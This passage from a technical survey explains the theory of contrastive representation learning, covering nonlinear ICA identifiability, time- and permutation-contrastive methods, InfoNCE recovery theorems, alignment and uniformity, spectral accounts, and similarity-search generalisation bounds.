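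Some researchers still develop the information account. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) uses InfoNCE and other bounds to analyse self-supervised methods. In *Understanding InfoNCE*, Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that no existing interpretation, including the information bound, fully explains how InfoNCE arranges a representation. In their analysis, the softmax probability for two views moves towards a value that depends on how often random distortions of the same original produce both, so views with common origins form clusters.

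## What do the learned representations recover about the data?

Many kinds of data depend on a few hidden variables, such as the position and lighting of an object in a photograph. If contrastive training recovers these variables, that would explain why its representations are useful. Gutmann and Hyvärinen used artificial noise to fit ICA models, in which the hidden sources are mixed linearly. From 2016, Hyvärinen also used classifiers to recover sources that had been mixed nonlinearly, which he calls "a principled approach to unsupervised deep learning".

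### Why nonlinear mixtures are hard to undo

Nonlinear ICA assumes that each observation x is a smooth, invertible function f(s) of independent sources s₁, …, s_n. The task is to recover the sources without knowing f. This is possible only if the model is identifiable, meaning that two sets of sources can produce the same distribution of observations only if they differ in harmless ways, such as their order.

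Even a linear model may not recover the original sources. If two sources are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them by any angle gives another pair of independent Gaussians, so no method can identify the original pair from the data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-Gaussian sources remove this problem for linear mixtures but not for nonlinear ones. A nonlinear function can transform any continuous sources into Gaussians, rotate them and transform them back. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the originals, yet each mixes both sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 how to construct such false solutions in general, so independence alone is not enough to identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture, however much data there is.

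Maximum likelihood is also difficult in practice because the density of x contains the Jacobian determinant of the inverse of f, which takes a lot of computation to optimise. This determinant measures how much the inverse stretches space around x. Comparing two densities that share the same f does not require the determinant.

### Telling time segments apart

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, supplied the missing structure by assuming that the distributions of the sources change over time. Time-contrastive learning has three steps:

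1. Cut a time series into segments, and label every time point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a network to name the segment of each point. The network computes n features h(x), and a softmax over the linear functions w_j·h(x) + b_j gives the probability of each segment j.
3. Discard the softmax and apply linear ICA to h(x).

The classifier therefore compares real data from different times, without any artificial noise. With unlimited data, segments of equal length, and the weights for segment 1 fixed at zero, Bayes' rule gives

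w_j·h(x) + b_j = ln p_j(x) − ln p₁(x),

where p_j is the density of x in segment j. Both densities contain the same Jacobian determinant, so it cancels, and the log density ratio depends only on how the sources changed.

Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first segment. The first source's variance rises to 4 only in the second segment, and the second source's only in the third. The log ratios of the densities in the second and third segments to the density in the first are then 0.375s₁² − 0.69 and 0.375s₂² − 0.69, so the features must contain s₁² and s₂², up to a linear transformation. If the two variances always rose and fell together, the ratios would contain only the sum s₁² + s₂², and nothing could separate the sources.

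The general theorem assumes that the log-density of each source in segment j is λᵢ(j)q(sᵢ) minus a normaliser. If the weights λᵢ vary independently enough across segments, the features equal the values q(sᵢ) up to an invertible linear transformation, which linear ICA then undoes. This recovers q(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ itself, and because q is typically something like a square or an absolute value, the sign of the source is lost. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the signs can be recovered in principle if q rises or falls steadily with |s|, but they warned that doing so might be very difficult.

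In simulations with 20 sources and nonlinear mixtures, time-contrastive learning recovered q(sᵢ) reasonably well, while a linear method, an older nonlinear method and an autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing function.

Hyvärinen and Morioka also used brain recordings from nine resting volunteers, made on 306 magnetic channels and cut into 12.5-second segments. They tested whether a linear classifier could use the features to tell if a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. Time-contrastive features gave higher accuracy than the alternatives, and networks with three or four layers did better than a single layer. Each recording session needed its own softmax, because a shared one mainly learned irrelevant differences between sessions. CPC had a similar problem when voice alone was enough to reject negatives.

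### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

Some sources keep the same distribution but have related values at successive moments. For these, Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, proposed permutation-contrastive learning. A binary classifier receives either two successive observations or one observation paired with another from a random time. The optimal log-odds are

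ln [p(x_t, x_{t−1}) / (p(x_t)p(x_{t−1}))],

which is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations. The Jacobian determinants cancel again. Since the sources are independent, this quantity is also the sum of the pointwise mutual information between each source and its own past.

If the dependence over time is strong enough and different enough from that of a Gaussian process, the method recovers each source up to a separate transformation. For Gaussian sources, it undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixture. If these sources all have the same variance and the same correlation with their past, for example, the log-odds contain only sums of squares and the sum of the products sᵢ(t)sᵢ(t−1). Rotating the sources changes none of these sums, so the method cannot identify the individual sources.

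*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) replaces the two observations from different times with two simultaneous measurements of related sources, each mixed by a different function, and shows that the theory is essentially the same.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, combined these ideas by introducing an observed auxiliary variable u. It can be the time, the previous observation, a class label, or the sound or text that accompanies an image. The classifier distinguishes true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. If the sources are independent given u, the optimal log-odds are

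Σ ln p(sᵢ|u) − ln p(s).

The network must compute its log-odds as a sum of terms, each combining u with only one feature, so the mixed derivative with respect to any two different features is zero. The mixed derivatives of the true log-odds must also be zero for every value of u. When u changes the source distributions in enough different ways, this is possible only if each feature depends on a single source.

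The method then recovers each source up to an invertible transformation of that source alone. The precise condition requires 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on the first and second derivatives of the source log-densities are independent. Gaussian sources are too simple to meet this condition. For such families, a second theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear mixture, as in time-contrastive learning.

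This general version no longer needs segments or a particular family of distributions. It requires the network to be invertible, although Hyvärinen and colleagues matched time-contrastive learning in their simulations without enforcing invertibility. The auxiliary variable also has to be chosen carefully, since a value computed from x can break the conditional independence. The original theorems also assume unlimited data, a limitation that *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) addresses.

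### InfoNCE on a sphere

A similar result holds for InfoNCE, as Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The hidden variables of each observation form a vector z of length 1, and these vectors are uniformly distributed over a sphere.
- The hidden vector z⁺ of the positive has a density proportional to e^(κ z·z⁺), which is a kind of bell curve on the sphere, centred on z. A larger κ keeps the positive closer.
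- The observation is x = g(z), where g is unknown but never gives two hidden vectors the same observation.
- The encoder is flexible and differentiable, and the lengths of its vectors suit κ and the temperature.

Because the hidden vectors are uniform, the density ratio of the positive is proportional to e^(κ z·z⁺). InfoNCE represents this ratio as the exponential of an inner product, so at the optimum the inner product of two representations is proportional to the inner product of the hidden vectors. Only rotations and reflections preserve all inner products on a sphere, so the encoder recovers the hidden vector up to a rotation or reflection, without using g. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this for unlimited negatives, but the density-ratio argument gives the same optimum for any K if the encoder can match the ratio exactly.

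They tested the theorem with ten hidden variables and a random three-layer network as g. After training, a linear regression from the representation to the true variables explained 99.42% of the variance, compared with 66.98% for the raw observations and 99.71% for a network trained on the true values. The figure stayed above 98% in all the mismatched cases they listed, where the distributions assumed for the hidden variables or the positives were wrong.

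Recovering the individual variables was harder than recovering a rotated mixture of them. For variables confined to a box, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that replacing the inner product with a suitable distance leaves only the variables' order, sign and scale unknown. When the encoder's output was also confined to a box, its average correlation with the true variables was between 98.6% and 99.9%. The correlation fell to between 44% and 60% when the output was unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of positives was the same in every direction. For the raw observations, it was 47%.

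Recovery also failed when the hidden variables were more tightly concentrated overall than the positives were around each query, because positives then looked like negatives. These are good tests of the theorem, but they require known hidden variables, so the same check can't be run on natural photographs.

### Hidden classes

An earlier account assumes hidden classes instead of continuous variables. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) treated a positive pair as two points from the same class, independent given that class. In the notation of *About contrastive unsupervised representation learning for classification and its convergence* (2020), such a pair has probability Σ ρ(c)D_c(x)D_c(x⁺), where ρ(c) is the frequency of class c and D_c is its distribution.

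By the theorem, an encoder with a low contrastive loss also allows good linear classification of these classes, on average over the possible tasks. With one negative, the loss is the smooth triplet loss that Sohn tested, which is a convex function of f(x)·f(x⁻) − f(x)·f(x⁺). Replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) with the mean vectors of their classes therefore cannot raise the average loss. This replacement gives the loss of a classifier that compares x with the two class means. The independence assumption is essential because without it the average of f(x⁺) for a given x need not be the class mean.

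That assumption is also the main weakness, because two crops of one dog photograph resemble each other far more than two random photographs of dogs do. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that the assumption is plausible if the classes are fine enough, such as one specific type of car. The guarantee then applies directly to these fine distinctions but only indirectly to broad categories. The same paper shows that non-negative features can recover each point's class memberships, up to order and scale, if the classes overlap little.

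A second objection is that the theory predicts that too many negatives do harm, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues point out that practical studies found the opposite. The prediction arises because, if a negative comes from the same class as the query, the two class means are equal and the loss bound is ln 2 however good the encoder is. With ten equally common classes, this happens 10% of the time with one negative, and it is almost certain to happen at least once with 64. However, Zimmermann and colleagues also cite later work in which such false negatives did cause some problems.

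*Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020) studies a looser connection between the contrastive task and the later task, which are linked only through hidden variables such as a document's topics.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola described what InfoNCE does to the vectors themselves, without assuming hidden variables, in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). As K grows, the loss minus ln K approaches the sum of two terms. With vectors of length 1 and temperature τ, they are:

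- alignment: −(average of f(x)·f(x⁺))/τ over positive pairs
- uniformity: the average over x of ln [average of exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) over independent x′]

The alignment loss is smallest when both members of every positive pair have the same vector. The uniformity loss is smallest when the vectors are spread evenly over the unit sphere. Both properties correlate with accuracy in later tasks.

Alignment and uniformity do not determine which photographs end up near each other. Suppose an encoder assigns a random direction to each photograph in a large collection and uses it for all views of that photograph. If no two photographs share a view, alignment is perfect and uniformity is nearly perfect, but cats and dogs are scattered at random. A linear classifier trained on some of these photographs would do no better than chance on the rest. The theorem describes the loss correctly, but it cannot by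 itself explain why real encoders group similar objects.

### Overlapping views

In 2021 Jeff HaoChen and colleagues proposed a spectral account that relies on views shared between photographs. They link two views with a weight equal to the probability that both come from the same photograph. Two photographs of cats may have no view in common and still be connected through a chain of other photographs. This relaxes Arora and colleagues' assumption that the views in a positive pair are independent given the class.

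Their loss is

−2 (average of f(x)·f(x⁺)) + (average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²).

Apart from a factor of −2, this objective is the polynomial estimator of Pihlaja and colleagues, with the inner product as the density ratio. Minimising it gives the approximation to the true ratio with the lowest average squared error possible for vectors with the chosen number of dimensions. The solution comes from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of links. Spectral clustering uses these eigenvectors to divide a network into groups. The theorem guarantees accurate linear classification if there are few links between classes and the network of views does not break into more separate groups than the representation has room for.

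Views of different photographs may almost never coincide. Each photograph would then form its own isolated group, and the guarantee would be vacuous.

Cheng and colleagues applied a similar description to InfoNCE itself. Their transition matrix contains the probability A_ij that distorting original i produces view j. For n candidates, their predicted target for the softmax probability of a pair is

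c₁ / (c₁ + (n − 1)c₂),

where c₁ is the probability that two distortions of one original produce the two views, and c₂ is the probability that distortions of independent originals do. The ratio c₁/c₂ is the familiar density ratio, so this target is what Bayes' rule gives when the other candidates have an average ratio of 1.

In a test with three kinds of view, the predicted probabilities for the first kind paired with each of the three were 0.00122, 0.00094 and 0.00087. Cheng and colleagues measured 0.00115, 0.00096 and 0.00089. The predictions correspond to density ratios of 1.22, 0.94 and 0.87, so their agreement with the measurements supports the density-ratio account as much as the clustering one. The analysis does not require positives to be independent within a class, but it assumes a finite list of views and similarities that can each vary freely. A real encoder cannot adjust each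 similarity separately, and three kinds of view are too few to test how much this matters.

### Why the encoder matters too

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues argued in 2022 that a theory of contrastive learning is incomplete if it considers only the loss and the views. When views of different images do not overlap, two encoders can have the same contrastive loss but very different accuracy. The random scatter described above is an extreme example. A convolutional network does not easily learn such a scatter, because it applies the same local filters across the whole image and tends to give similar images similar representations.

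Overlap also affects the recovery theorem. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) formulated a diversity condition, which requires that positives for almost any query can fall in any region of the hidden space where data occur. Zimmermann and colleagues' bell curve meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere. Ordinary image distortions usually do not, since they change a dog's colour or position but never turn it into a car.

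Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that recovery up to rotation is then no longer optimal. The hidden vector has a part u that positives share and a part v that changes between them. Shrinking v slightly and rescaling the vector to length 1 brings positives closer together and barely changes the uniformity term, so the total loss is lower than for any rotation. Their proof for the case where the condition holds also removes the earlier assumption that the encoder is differentiable.

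They tested this on a three-dimensional sphere with five different observation functions. A general-purpose network served as the encoder, except in the last column, where the encoder's design matched the inverse of the observation function. The share of variance that linear regression explained was:

| Observation function | All coordinates vary | One coordinate fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
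|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |

In the first row, training destroyed most of the hidden vector's structure even though the encoder received that vector itself as input. A flexible encoder can probably ignore the two changing coordinates and map the values of the fixed one onto a curve that winds around the sphere, which gives good alignment and uniformity. The alternative distributions in Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations all let every hidden variable change, which may be why recovery was robust there.

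The corrected loss draws its negatives from points that share the fixed coordinate with the query. This makes a rotation optimal again, but other solutions are equally good, and in practice the fixed features are unknown. The matched encoder did much better, so the right architecture can compensate for limited views, but designing it required knowing how the observations arose.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained three encoders of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network was more accurate than a vision transformer, which compares patches of an image, and both were more accurate than a plain network that treats the image as a list of numbers. Removing random crops from the distortions widened the gap between the convolutional and plain networks. This agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' argument, although accuracy on photographs does not measure how well an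 encoder recovers hidden variables.

Losing the features that change between views may even be the aim. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under suitable assumptions, contrastive learning with distorted views identifies the unchanged features as a block. Those features are more useful than the camera angle for recognising dogs, but losing the angle is a disadvantage in any task that depends on it.

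### Searching for similar items

Many applications use representations to search for similar items, which requires neither hidden classes nor the recovery of hidden variables. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) compares two randomised searches among K new items. Given a query c, the learned search picks item x with probability proportional to exp(f(c)·f(x)/τ), while the ideal search uses the true density ratio p(x|c)/p(x) instead. The InfoNCE loss minus ln K differs from the average cross-entropy between the two searches by an error that shrinks like 1/K. When K is large, a lower loss therefore brings the learned search closer to the ideal one.

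This result drops the assumptions of a sphere, an invertible observation function and hidden classes. Positives need not have the same overall distribution as the data, but they must fall where data can occur. This condition is the reverse of the diversity condition and much easier to satisfy.

However, the constants in the error bound can be very large. One term is 4/(τK) times the average squared density ratio over independent pairs, and that average is at least e^I, where I is the mutual information in nats. If two crops share 20 bits, the average exceeds a million. With τ = 0.5 and K = 65,536 negatives, the term is then at least 128, even though two scores can differ by at most 4. For such images, the theorem shows what training aims to learn, but its error bound is too loose to be useful at practical values of K.

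Whiteley also studied generalisation, or how well a low training loss carries over to new data. The bound of Arora and colleagues contained a factor that grew with √K, which again made using many negatives seem harmful. Whiteley's bound preserves the averaging over negatives inside the loss, so it levels off as K grows, provided the encoder's output changes smoothly with its parameters. This removes the √K penalty, but a larger K still brings more negatives from the query's own class.
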